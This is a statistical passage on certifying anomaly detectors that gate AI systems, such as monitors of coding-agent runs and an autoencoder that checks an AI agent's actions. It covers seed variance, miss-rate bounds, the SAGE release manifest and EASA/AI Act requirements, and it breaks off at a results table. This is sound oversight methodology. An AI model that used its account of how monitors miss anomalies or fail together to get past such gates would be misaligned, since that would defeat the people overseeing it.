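The standard deviation and the standard error both often appear after a ± sign, so they are easy to confuse. DOMINANT, one of the detectors of failed coding-agent runs, had a mean AUROC of 0.631 over 20 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Its standard error is 0.164/√20 = 0.037. With 2,000 seeds the standard error would fall to about 0.004, but a single trained copy would still typically be about 0.16 away from the mean. Someone who took 0.631 ± 0.037 for the range of the copies would wrongly expect nearly all of them to beat guessing.

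Some software calculates the standard deviation across *S* seeds by dividing by *S* instead of *S* − 1, which gives a smaller value. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and notes that dividing by *S* − 1 then gives a standard deviation 1.22 times as large. A report should therefore state which divisor it uses.

### Seeds, test items and their interaction

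The measured average also depends on which anomalies the testers happened to try. Let *Y* be 1 if copy *j* misses anomaly *i* and 0 if it catches it, and write

$$Y_{ji}=\mu+a_j+b_i+e_{ji}$$

Here μ is the recipe's average miss rate, *a* is how much worse than average the copy is, and *b* is how much harder than average the anomaly is. The remainder *e* is the interaction, which covers cases such as a good copy missing an easy anomaly. If all *S* copies judge the same *n* anomalies, the variance of the measured average is

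$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Sn}$$

More runs shrink the first and last terms, and more anomalies shrink the last two.

This example uses an invented recipe with an average miss rate of 10%, σₐ² = 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 points between copies), σ_b² = 0.06 and σₑ² = 0.0296. The three variances must add up to 0.09, because a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 10% has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9. The verdict disagreement between two copies is 2(σₐ² + σₑ²), or 6% of the anomalies. The table gives the standard error of the measured miss rate in percentage points.

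| | 100 anomalies | 1,000 anomalies | 10,000 anomalies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 runs | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 50 runs | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited runs | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With 100 anomalies, 45 extra training runs barely reduce the standard error. If testers make only five runs, collecting more anomalies can't bring it below 2/√5, or about 0.9 points.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a similar model for the AUROC, where the test items include normal inputs as well as anomalies. They also show that accuracy can vary much more or somewhat less between training runs than between draws of test examples, depending on the task. Their data came from 25 separately trained copies of BERT that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released in *The MultiBERTs*. On a reasoning task with 277 test examples, the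 copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, while redrawing the examples would change one copy's accuracy by about 2.9 points. On a sentiment task with 872 examples, the copies varied by only 0.5 points, and redrawing the examples would change each copy's accuracy by about 0.9 points.

On the sentiment task, 82% of the examples were so easy that all 25 copies got them right. The copies therefore looked steady, and a tester could not have told from the spread between them that the test set was small. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) gives the same warning about its own repeated runs, which varied by less than 0.5 points on fixed test items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error from a test set of 1,000 items.

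*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) finds that the split into training and test data contributes much more variance than the starting weights, and recommends using several random splits instead of one fixed test set. An owner who wants to isolate the effect of retraining still needs fixed test items, but should include the uncertainty from those items in the result.

### Real differences between copies

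A small test set also exaggerates the differences between copies. Measuring miss rates on *n* anomalies adds σₑ²/*n* to the true variance between copies, σₐ². In the invented example, if the true miss rates had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the rates measured on 100 anomalies would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a correction. Let *V* be the variance of the copies' measured error rates and *pᵢ* the share of copies that get item *i* wrong. The variance of the true error rates is then about

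$$\hat\sigma_a^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

(With few runs, each *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) needs multiplying by *S*/(*S* − 1), and the estimate is noisy enough to come out negative.)

Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times. Across runs, its accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The correction reduced this to 0.03, so the trained copies were almost equally accurate on new images of the same kind.

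It would be risky to assume the same of anomaly detectors, because Jordan found two exceptions that are relevant to them. The first is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned a large version of BERT 1,000 times, nearly all of the 2.2-point spread was real. The second is test data that differ from the training data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the corrected standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Anomalies differ from the training data by definition, so an owner should calculate the correction rather than dismiss the spread as noise.

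### The t-interval over runs

The usual 95% interval for the average over runs, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for results from several seeds, is

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt S}$$

where *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *S* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are few runs, to allow for the error in *s*. With five runs *t* is 2.78, and the interval is ±2.78/√5, or ±1.24 standard deviations.

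The spread is even harder to estimate. If the results are normally distributed, (*S* − 1)*s*²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution, which gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ. With five runs, σ may be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample standard deviation *s*, so an owner who measures 2 points can't rule out a true value of 5.7.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | True standard deviation | Chance of seeing no collapse |
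|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | ±1.24*s* | 0.60*s* to 2.87*s* | 77% |
| 10 | ±0.72*s* | 0.69*s* to 1.83*s* | 60% |
| 20 | ±0.47*s* | 0.76*s* to 1.46*s* | 36% |
| 50 | ±0.28*s* | 0.84*s* to 1.25*s* | 8% |

The last column assumes that one training run in 20 collapses, producing a far worse copy than the others. Collapses are the main reason t-intervals fail. Suppose most copies miss about 5% of anomalies and one in 20 misses 60%, so the true average is 7.75%. Five runs usually include no collapsed copy, and the interval is then too narrow around 5% to include the true average. If one of the five has collapsed, the interval runs from about −15% to 47%, which is too wide to be useful and includes impossible values. The nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 23% of the time.

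When Jordan fine-tuned large BERT models, accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs, although the standard deviation was only 2.2 points. When some runs collapse, the average may be close to almost none of their results, so reporting the number of collapsed runs and the results of the others separately is more informative.

Even with well-behaved results, a t-interval over runs on one test set covers only the average on that test set. It omits the σ_b²/*n* term because every run is scored on the same items.

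### Resampling both runs and test items

Sellam and colleagues proposed a bootstrap that includes the test items. For a miss rate, it works as follows:

1. Draw *S* runs at random from the *S* available ones, with replacement.
2. Draw *n* anomalies in the same way, and use the same draw for every run.
3. Calculate the average miss rate of the drawn runs on the drawn anomalies.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

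For an AUROC, step 2 draws the anomalies and the normal inputs separately.

Resampling only the models or only the test items can make a result look too certain. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 copies of the model for each method and a test set covering 60 occupations. One method seemed to leave less bias. The p-value, defined as the share of resamples in which the difference was reversed, was 0.005 when they resampled only the copies, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

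Knopov and Shvai simulated how often such intervals contain the true difference between two training methods. When seeds caused most of the variation, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 84% of the time with two runs per method, but 94–95% with five to eight. Intervals from few runs are too narrow because resampling *S* values shrinks the estimated variance of their mean by a factor of (*S* − 1)/*S*, which is one half for two runs and four fifths for five. When copies agreed more closely about individual items, the intervals contained the true difference only 90% of the time even with five runs.

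The interval can also be too wide, which is an error on the cautious side. When the interaction dominated, the interval contained the true difference 98–100% of the time, because resampling runs and items together counts the interaction about three times. Researchers with a single copy often resample only the test items. When seed variance was large, intervals made this way contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and extra runs did not help.

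Bootstrapping only resamples the original runs, so it cannot account for a collapse that occurred in none of them. For this reason, *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which repeats its main experiments with four seeds, states that its bootstrap intervals describe only the variation among those four runs, and it plots every run's result.

### Choosing the number of runs

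To estimate the average to within ±*w*, the owner needs about (*ts*/*w*)² runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, an interval of ±1 point takes 18 runs, and halving it to ±0.5 points takes 64, roughly four times as many. For estimating the spread, the table is a better guide. Five runs give only its order of magnitude, 20 put it within about 50%, and 50 within about 25%.

The owner has to know *s* before starting, so the usual advice is to make a few pilot runs, but a pilot often underestimates the spread. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, a few of which were much worse than the rest. They aimed for an 80% chance of showing that two equally good sets of runs were equivalent within a given margin. When they chose the number of runs from a pilot of five per set, the actual chance was 66%, and two thirds of the pilots led to too few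 runs. In 60% of pilots, none of the ten runs used a seed from the worst 5%.

Planning cautiously, with the upper 80% confidence limit on the standard deviation, raised the chance to 80%. For a single recipe and a pilot of five runs, this limit is 1.56 times the sample standard deviation. An owner whose pilot has a standard deviation of 2 points would plan for 3.1 points and make 40 runs instead of 18.

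Repeating runs doesn't make a rate reliable if the rate depends on a handful of inputs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes this point about the slowest 1% of requests to a computer system, where a run with too few requests gives an unstable figure however often it is repeated. Similarly, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 1,000 normal inputs amounts to one false alarm per run.

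### Comparing two detectors

If an owner compares detectors A and B by running both under the same conditions and subtracting the results, the variance of each difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ is the correlation between paired results. If both have the same variance and ρ is 0.8, pairing reduces the variance of the difference to a fifth, so a fifth of the runs give the same precision.

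Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in 25 copies of BERT before and after extra training. The bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original copies, but the extra training lowered it in most of them. The average drop of 0.16 was therefore statistically significant (p = 0.001), even though the scores before and after overlapped.

Using the same seed number for both detectors isn't enough to create such a correlation. Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods that happened to share seeds, and scores for the same images correlated almost equally between runs with the same seed (0.878) and runs with different seeds (0.876). The paired runs should share something more substantial, such as a data split, a reference set or a pretrained network.

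A common test for paired results is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones favour one detector. With five pairs, the most extreme outcome is that all five favour the same detector, which would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 if the detectors were equally good. Five pairs therefore cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, however large A's margins over B are. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

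A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two detectors are equally good, which matters to an owner who wants to replace one recipe with a cheaper one. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance a margin δ that is too small to matter, then declaring the detectors equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. For two equally good detectors whose results both have standard deviation τ, an 80% chance of success takes roughly

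$$17\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each, plus one or two if the number is small.

In one example, two ways of training a model to detect unfamiliar images had mean AUROCs of 0.702 and 0.708, with two runs each. The methods would count as equivalent if their mean AUROCs differed by less than 0.01, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Even if the methods were identical, a test with two runs each would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. With the observed spread of 0.008, the test would need 12 runs per method if they were identical, or about 42 if the true difference were the measured 0.006. These estimates are rough because the spread was itself estimated from two runs per method.

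A seed may do well on one test set by chance, so comparing the best seed of each detector does not remove the need for many runs. In Jordan's experiment, the copies of the model that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

### When the benchmark matters more than the seed

Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, studied how much a ranking of detectors depends on how researchers set up the benchmark. They ranked seven classical detectors on random selections from 690 datasets. They then varied one factor at a time (the datasets, the performance measure, the detectors' settings or the random seeds), with 100 random choices for each factor, and calculated the standard deviation of each detector's rank.

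The average over the detectors was about 0.34 ranks. That is large compared with the differences between detectors, since the best and worst average ranks were only 1.51 apart. Five of the seven detectors came first in more than 10% of all settings. According to Klüttermann and colleagues, trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one in which a given competitive detector came first.

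The choice of datasets and detector settings mattered most, and the seeds mattered very little. This is consistent with the large seed effects in single detectors, because a typical ranking averages over 100 datasets, and at least two of the seven detectors (nearest neighbours and LOF) use no random numbers. Klüttermann and colleagues advise researchers with limited computing power to add datasets before seeds. That is sensible for someone who wants to know which detector is best in general, but an owner with one gate and one kind of data needs to add seeds.

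Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) show in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* how misleading a single data split can be. Their detector compares patches of a product photograph with stored patches from normal photographs. When it wrongly flags a normal product, a simulated inspector corrects it, and the detector stores that product's patches too. They tested this on the 15 products of MVTec AD, with 20 random splits per product. Each split used 70% of the test images for corrections and the rest to measure the effect.

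For toothbrushes, the AUROC rose by 0.146 on average and improved in 19 of the 20 splits. But the change in a single split ranged from −0.03 to +0.31, so someone who ran only one split could have concluded that the method was useless or highly effective. Retraining didn't contribute to this spread, because the network that produces the features was frozen. The main problem was the small test set. Each split left about 13 toothbrush images for testing, probably four normal and nine defective. They form only 36 pairs of one normal and one defective image, and reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.028.

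Abbas and colleagues first concluded from a single seed that reviewing errors in random order worked better than a more targeted order on nine of 11 products. They retracted the claim after the difference disappeared over 20 splits.

The study used Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are many comparisons. With 15 products, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which takes at least ten pairs. The study's 20 splits meet this requirement, but they all reuse the same 42 toothbrush images, so the results are not independent and the p-values are probably too small. Extra splits average out the effect of how the images are divided, but they don't provide the information that new images would.

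### A reporting checklist

Some software already makes repeated runs easy. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) presents a framework for detectors that look for intrusions in records of how a computer's programs, files and network connections interact. The framework includes eight published detectors, and a single option retrains any of them several times, five by default. It then reports the mean of each performance measure and the standard deviation, both in absolute terms and relative to the mean.

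The user also chooses the stage at which each repetition starts. Earlier stages stay fixed, so a late start leaves out any randomness in them. Bilot and colleagues recommend repetition because only some runs learn features that help detect attacks. Five runs will often reveal this instability, but the owner of a gate needs more than three summary figures.

The table lists what a report should contain, with entries for the invented recipe that misses 10% of anomalies.

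| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Every source of variation, and what stayed fixed | All seeds and GPU arithmetic varied; data, settings and test inputs stayed fixed |
| Number of runs | The number, the reason for it, and any runs left out | 20 runs, chosen in advance; none left out |
| Every run's result | Miss rate and false-alarm rate for each copy | A file with 20 pairs of rates |
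| Worst run | Its result, and the number of collapsed runs | Miss rate 14%; no collapses |
| Interval | The method, and whether it includes test items | 8.2% to 11.8% for the average miss rate; 95% bootstrap over runs and 1,000 anomalies |
| Operating point | The threshold rule and the error rates it gives | New threshold for each copy, aiming for 1% false alarms on 10,000 calibration inputs |
| Verdict disagreement | Separate figures for anomalies and normal inputs | 6% of anomalies; 0.4% of normal inputs |

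## Certifying one trained detector or the procedure that trains it

Results like those in the checklist describe detectors that testers have already measured, but an approver needs a claim about how the gate will perform in the future. The owner can claim either that one frozen detector misses fewer than, for example, 1% of the anomalies in a defined population, or that most detectors trained by a given procedure will meet that limit, including those not yet trained.

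### A limit for one frozen detector

With only one copy, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of anomalies in the test, not from the seed.

Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the testers draw *n* anomalies independently from the population. The detector catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1% or more, this probability would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A detector that catches all 299 anomalies therefore has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. (The same arithmetic gave 299 normal inputs for a 1% limit on false alarms.)

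A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. Testers can allow *x* misses if they use enough anomalies to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,0.01^i\,0.99^{n-i}\le 0.05$$

The table gives the smallest such *n*, and the chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes.

| Misses allowed | Anomalies needed | Chance that the 0.5% detector passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
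| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan to try 299 anomalies but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one miss, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The weakest premise is that the tested anomalies represent those that will occur in use. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) shows how much this matters, using a monitor that checks photographs of car welds and raises an alarm if one is too blurred, dark or bright for the AI model that inspects the weld. LNE, an independent testing body, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images.

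| Type of anomaly | Share caught | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 10% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 4% |
| Too dark | 99% | 1% |
| Too bright | 100% | 0% |

With equal numbers of each type, the overall miss rate would be just under 4%. If 70% of the anomalies were vertical blur and each of the other types made up 10%, it would be 7.5%. With only dark and bright images, it would be about 0.5%. The monitor follows fixed rules and has no training seed, so these differences come entirely from the choice of anomalies.

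Neither a larger test nor a better formula fixes a poor choice of anomalies. The certificate should therefore name the population tested, for example "jailbreak prompts from these four families, collected before June", because a 1% limit on known attacks doesn't establish the same limit for all attacks. As with calibration inputs, related anomalies also provide less evidence, so 300 rewordings of one attack are worth far less than 300 separate attacks.

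### A limit for copies that nobody has trained yet

To make a claim about a recipe, testers count training runs instead of anomalies. Let *q* be the share of all possible runs that produce a copy within the limit. If the runs make their random choices independently, all *S* of them pass with probability *q*^*S*. Values of *q* that make this probability less than 5% are implausible once every run has passed, which leaves

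$$q\ge 0.05^{1/S}$$

| Runs, all passing | Share of future runs that pass (95% confidence) |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | at least 86% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

Five training runs without a failure are thus compatible with a procedure that fails almost half the time. Twelve of Choi and colleagues' 59 false-answer detectors had a balanced accuracy below 0.70. If 0.70 had been the passing threshold, five detectors picked at random from the 59 would have had a 31% chance of all passing.

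A recipe can still qualify after a failure, but it needs more runs. With one failure, it takes 93 runs to show that at least 95% of copies pass. The same kind of calculation can also count against a recipe. Three of the 25 copies of the Graph Deviation Network, the water-treatment detector, had unusually low F1 scores, so the true share of such copies could be as high as 28%.

Even if 59 training runs all produce good detectors, the procedure could still have a 5% chance of producing a bad one on each run. At that rate, an owner who retrains every month would have a 46% chance of producing at least one bad detector within a year.

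The claim also covers only the kinds of variation the runs included. If all 59 runs used the same reference set, they are evidence about new seeds but not about new data. An owner who will retrain on fresh data should give each test run its own sample of normal data, with the samples ideally collected at different times.

### Predicting the next copy's miss rate

Counting passes ignores how close each copy came to the limit. If the miss rates roughly follow a bell curve, testers can use the rates themselves. The next run will differ from the measured mean *x̄* because of its own deviation, with variance σ², and because the mean contains an error, with variance σ²/*S*. Adding the two variances gives the 95% prediction interval for one new run:

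$$\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{S}}$$

After five runs, *t* is 2.78, so the interval is ±2.78 × √1.2, or ±3.04 sample standard deviations. This is about two and a half times as wide as the interval for the mean.

A prediction interval covers a single future run. An owner who plans to retrain many times needs a tolerance bound, a limit that a stated share of all future runs will meet, with stated confidence. Only the upper limit matters for miss rates, so the bound has the form *x̄* + *ks*, where *x̄* is the sample mean and *s* is the sample standard deviation. The multiplier *k* allows for error in estimating both. The table uses an invented recipe with a mean miss rate of 10% and a sample standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

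| Runs | Prediction interval for the next run | Bound that 95% of runs will meet (95% confidence) |
|---:|---|---|
| 5 | ±3.04*s*: 3.9% to 16.1% | +4.20*s*: 18.4% |
| 20 | ±2.14*s*: 5.7% to 14.3% | +2.40*s*: 14.8% |
| 59 | ±2.02*s*: 6.0% to 14.0% | +2.03*s*: 14.1% |

More runs bring the multipliers down towards 1.96 and 1.64, but never to zero, because the copies really do differ.

For a limit of 15%, 20 runs would be enough here, compared with the 59 that counting requires. The saving depends on the assumption that miss rates follow a bell curve, and a bell curve fitted to 20 good runs would not predict collapsed copies. With 59 runs, the owner doesn't need that assumption. The chance that all 59 fall among the best 95% of possible runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the highest miss rate among them is a tolerance bound.

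### When a pass is itself uncertain

So far, "pass" has meant that a copy's true miss rate is within the limit. Testers see only a measured rate, and on a small test set the two rates can easily fall on different sides of the limit.

Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 5% and the test has 100 anomalies, so a trained detector passes if it misses at most five. A detector with a true miss rate of 6% passes 44% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 4% fails 21% of the time. The number of detectors that pass therefore depends on both the training procedure and chance in the test.

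More runs don't remove this problem if all the copies are tested on the same anomalies. If those anomalies happen to be easy, every copy is more likely to pass, so 59 passes could reflect one lucky choice of test set.

Testers can make a pass mean more by demanding stronger evidence from each copy. Suppose they want 95% confidence overall. They can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the limited number of runs and 2.5% for the limited number of anomalies, and divide the second allowance among the 59 copies. Each copy then has to catch all of *n* anomalies, where

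$$0.99^n\le\frac{0.025}{59}$$

The smallest such *n* is 773, and the testers can use the same 773 anomalies for every copy. If none of the 59 copies misses any of them, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 0.025^(1/59), or 94%, of future copies have a miss rate below 1%. Few recipes would pass, because the copies would need true miss rates far below 1%, so a looser limit is more realistic for most gates.

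### Picking the best of 20 copies

An owner who has trained 20 copies will want to deploy the best one. If the copies are equally good and their measured results vary by chance in a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average.

For example, suppose all 20 copies have a true miss rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own set of 100 anomalies. The measured rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 will average about 5%, half the true rate, although the copy chosen for that result is no better than the rest.

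Selective reporting also undermines the binomial bound. A copy with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of catching all 299 anomalies in a test. If 20 such copies are each tested on a separate set of 299, the chance that at least one catches them all is 64%, and a certificate based only on that copy's result has almost no value.

The remedy is to choose the copy on one set of anomalies and test it on another set not used in the choice. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, plans to compare AI models this way. Researchers would use 40% of the test cases to find the models that look safest and least safe, and keep the other 60% locked until they have fixed that choice and the analysis code. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, similarly warns in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the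 test set, in which case developers need a new, independent one.

If fresh anomalies are unavailable, the owner can correct for the selection with a stricter test. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 20 copies raises the number of anomalies the chosen copy must catch without a miss from 299 to 597.

Some of the best copy's advantage may be real, particularly for detectors that vary as much as those for failed coding-agent runs. If so, selecting it is worthwhile, and the fresh test measures how much of the gain remains. The result applies only to that copy, not to its seed. An owner who always trains 20 copies and keeps the best can certify that whole procedure as the recipe. Each run then consists of 20 trainings and a selection, so 59 runs take 1,180 trainings.

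### Does freezing the detector solve the problem?

The argument for freezing a detector is that once the owner stores one copy and stops retraining, nobody needs to know how other copies would have behaved. A few hundred good anomalies are then enough to test the stored copy, and no repeated training is needed. The MAA (2025), which regulates British military aviation, recommends that early machine-learning applications use models that "remain fixed" during integration and use.

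The objection to certifying one trained detector is that few trained detectors stay in service for long, because new data, new software or a new monitored model can force the owner to retrain. Zhao argues in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that a certification process lasting several years is untenable when developers release new models weekly or even daily. An owner who refuses to retrain may have a certificate for a population of inputs that the gate no longer receives.

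An owner can test each new copy, but this works only if the owner accepts a failure instead of changing the seed and trying again until a copy passes. Retrying in this way is the best-of-20 problem spread over time. If every copy had a miss rate of 1% and had to catch all of 299 fresh anomalies to pass, ten attempts would produce at least one pass about 40% of the time. The approver therefore needs to know how many copies the owner trained and tested, not just the last result.

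For a gate that changes once every few years, a frozen detector with a fresh test is the better choice. For a gate that is retrained often, certifying the training recipe and testing each new copy work well together. Suppose the recipe has passed its 59 runs, so at most 5% of copies exceed the 1% limit. At most 5% of those would pass a new test with 299 anomalies, so fewer than three new copies in 1,000 would be both over the limit and approved. If half of all copies exceeded the limit, as many as 25 in 1,000 could be both over the limit and approved.

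### SAGE and approval tied to exact files

A certificate for a frozen detector is useful only if the gate really runs the copy that the testers approved. Eslamimehr's SAGE is a design for enforcing this in generative AI systems, including the detectors that guard them. Before release, the developer writes a manifest that contains:

- cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, to identify the exact model, prompt, tools and routing
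- the measured risk *q̄* and the maximum allowed risk β in each of six areas, such as cyberattacks and fraud
- confirmation that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and approval are in place
- any unresolved findings that block release
- an expiry date

Independent security and safety approvers sign the manifest. The system may go live only if the signatures are valid, the files match their hashes, the date has not passed, no blocking finding remains, every control is ready, and *q̄* ≤ β in every area. Any material change revokes the approval, and the developer must then re-evaluate the system and obtain new signatures. If something goes wrong in service, the controller can restore an earlier approved version, but it can't approve a new one or change the limits.

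Under such a rule, a retrained detector is a new artefact. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so even a rerun with the same seed may need new approval. The hash doesn't measure the size of a change, so a harmless rebuild and a collapsed copy would both lose approval. That is a sensible default, because the owner can't tell them apart without a test. For an anomaly detector, the manifest should also cover the threshold, the network that supplies the features, and the software and number format. Zhao's proposal includes some of this context, since it attaches each safety claim to a file's hash and records conditions such as the dataset and the library version.

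When applying the rule *q̄* ≤ β, an owner should set the risk figure *q̄* to an upper confidence limit on the miss rate rather than the raw miss rate. A detector that caught all of ten anomalies would have a raw miss rate of zero and satisfy any limit. Eslamimehr warns that an observed rate of zero doesn't make the true rate negligible. In SAGE's experiment, four AI models showed no harmful compliance in 30 to 37 scored responses each. Even if all 37 had been independent answers to harmful requests, finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above 7.8%.

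Owners might hope to meet a strict limit by combining several certified detectors, so that an anomaly gets through only if all of them miss it. Two detectors that each miss at most 1% would together miss at most 0.01% if their errors were independent. Without that assumption, Eslamimehr shows, the limit is still 1%. If some shared fault with probability γ can disable every detector at once, and the errors ε are otherwise independent, the bound is

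$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\prod_j\varepsilon_j$$

With γ = 0.5%, the bound for two such detectors is 0.51%, and adding more detectors cannot bring it below 0.5%. Detectors trained by the same procedure share their design and usually their data, so using a different seed gives little reason to assume they are independent.

SAGE has not yet controlled a real release. Eslamimehr specified its signing, admission and rollback services but did not deploy them. A formal check of an eight-state model confirmed that the system becomes inactive after its manifest expires or changes. The check shows that the rules are consistent, but it can't show that any detector is accurate.

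### What official texts require

EASA's March 2024 guidance treats the stability of training and the stability of a trained model as separate objectives. Under Objective LM-11, the applicant should provide an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithms. The accompanying advice concentrates on changes in the training data, such as replaced data points or wrong labels, but says applicants may also consider other sources, including "random initialisation of the model". Objective LM-12 covers whether one trained model's output stays stable when its inputs vary, for example because of sensor noise. An applicant could therefore meet LM-12 with a frozen detector without learning how a retrained one would behave.

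Another objective, LM-07-SL, is to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. EASA suggests resampling the data to estimate how much a type of model varies, which in practice means training the model more than once. "SL" stands for supervised learning, so the objective may not apply to a detector trained without labelled anomalies. For unsupervised learning, EASA initially limits the guidance to items that need only low levels of development assurance, partly because verifying how well these models generalise is harder.

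Under the guidance, applicants should also check that converting or compressing a frozen model has not harmed its behaviour, and assess any differences in hardware and mathematical libraries between training and use. These checks address the numerical differences that can change a frozen detector's verdicts.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. EASA's rules are still developing. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance.

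Those requirements include Article 15 of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A retrained gate that misses twice as many anomalies as its predecessor would be hard to call consistent. But Article 15 doesn't specify how much variation is acceptable, or whether developers should measure it across inputs, over time or between trained copies.

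Article 15 does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the earlier dates, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared by then.

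Neither Article 15's consistency requirement nor EASA's objectives on stability and reproducibility mention random seeds by name or set a number of training runs. EASA's reference to random initialisation comes closest, but it is a suggestion. The standards still in development could set a number, but for now an owner who wants to certify a training procedure has to choose the number of runs and justify it to the approver.

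## Stability testing before release, and repairs when a detector fails

One set of training runs can help decide both whether to approve a single frozen detector and whether to approve the training recipe. In this section's invented example, a company lets an AI agent act on its computer systems, and an autoencoder gate checks each action before the agent takes it. The company wants the gate to miss at most 5% of anomalous actions.

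### The test in nine steps

1. Write down the claim and the pass rule. A gate that blocked everything would miss nothing, so the company also limits false alarms to 1.5%. A copy passes if it misses at most 38 of 1,000 anomalies and flags at most 129 of 10,000 normal actions. A copy exactly at either limit would meet that part of the rule less than 5% of the time. The recipe passes if all 20 copies do, which would support a claim that at least 85% of future copies are acceptable. (Strict 95% confidence in that claim would need a harder test for each copy.)
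2. Fix the data, code, software versions and hardware, and lock away a second set of anomalies and normal actions for the final test. In Lu and Yan's study, two runs moved from a GPU to a CPU while the extra seeds ran on a GPU, so part of the difference between those runs may come from the hardware.
3. Choose which random sources vary. The company varies every seed and leaves GPU arithmetic free, but uses one reference set throughout.
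4. Run a pilot. Five copies miss between 28 and 35 anomalies. They don't count towards the 20, because the company may still change the settings.
5. Make the planned runs, with seeds listed in advance. If a machine crashes, the company repeats the run with the same seed, but a bad result stays in.
6. Set each copy's threshold by the declared rule, here the 100th-largest score on 10,000 calibration inputs.
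7. Record every score and verdict, with one row per input and one column per copy.
8. Apply the pass rule.
9. Choose a copy and test it once on the locked data.

Leaving out one seeded source of randomness in step 3 may matter little, because a single source can produce nearly the full spread in results, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same for a language model. Leaving out new data could matter more, because no seed reproduces their effect.

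### One bad run in 20

The company's 20 copies give these results on the first 1,000 anomalies:

| Copies | Anomalies missed by each |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 31, 27, 35, 29, 33 |
| 6–10 | 24, 36, 30, 28, 34 |
| 11–15 | 32, 29, 312, 26, 37 |
| 16–20 | 30, 33, 28, 35, 31 |

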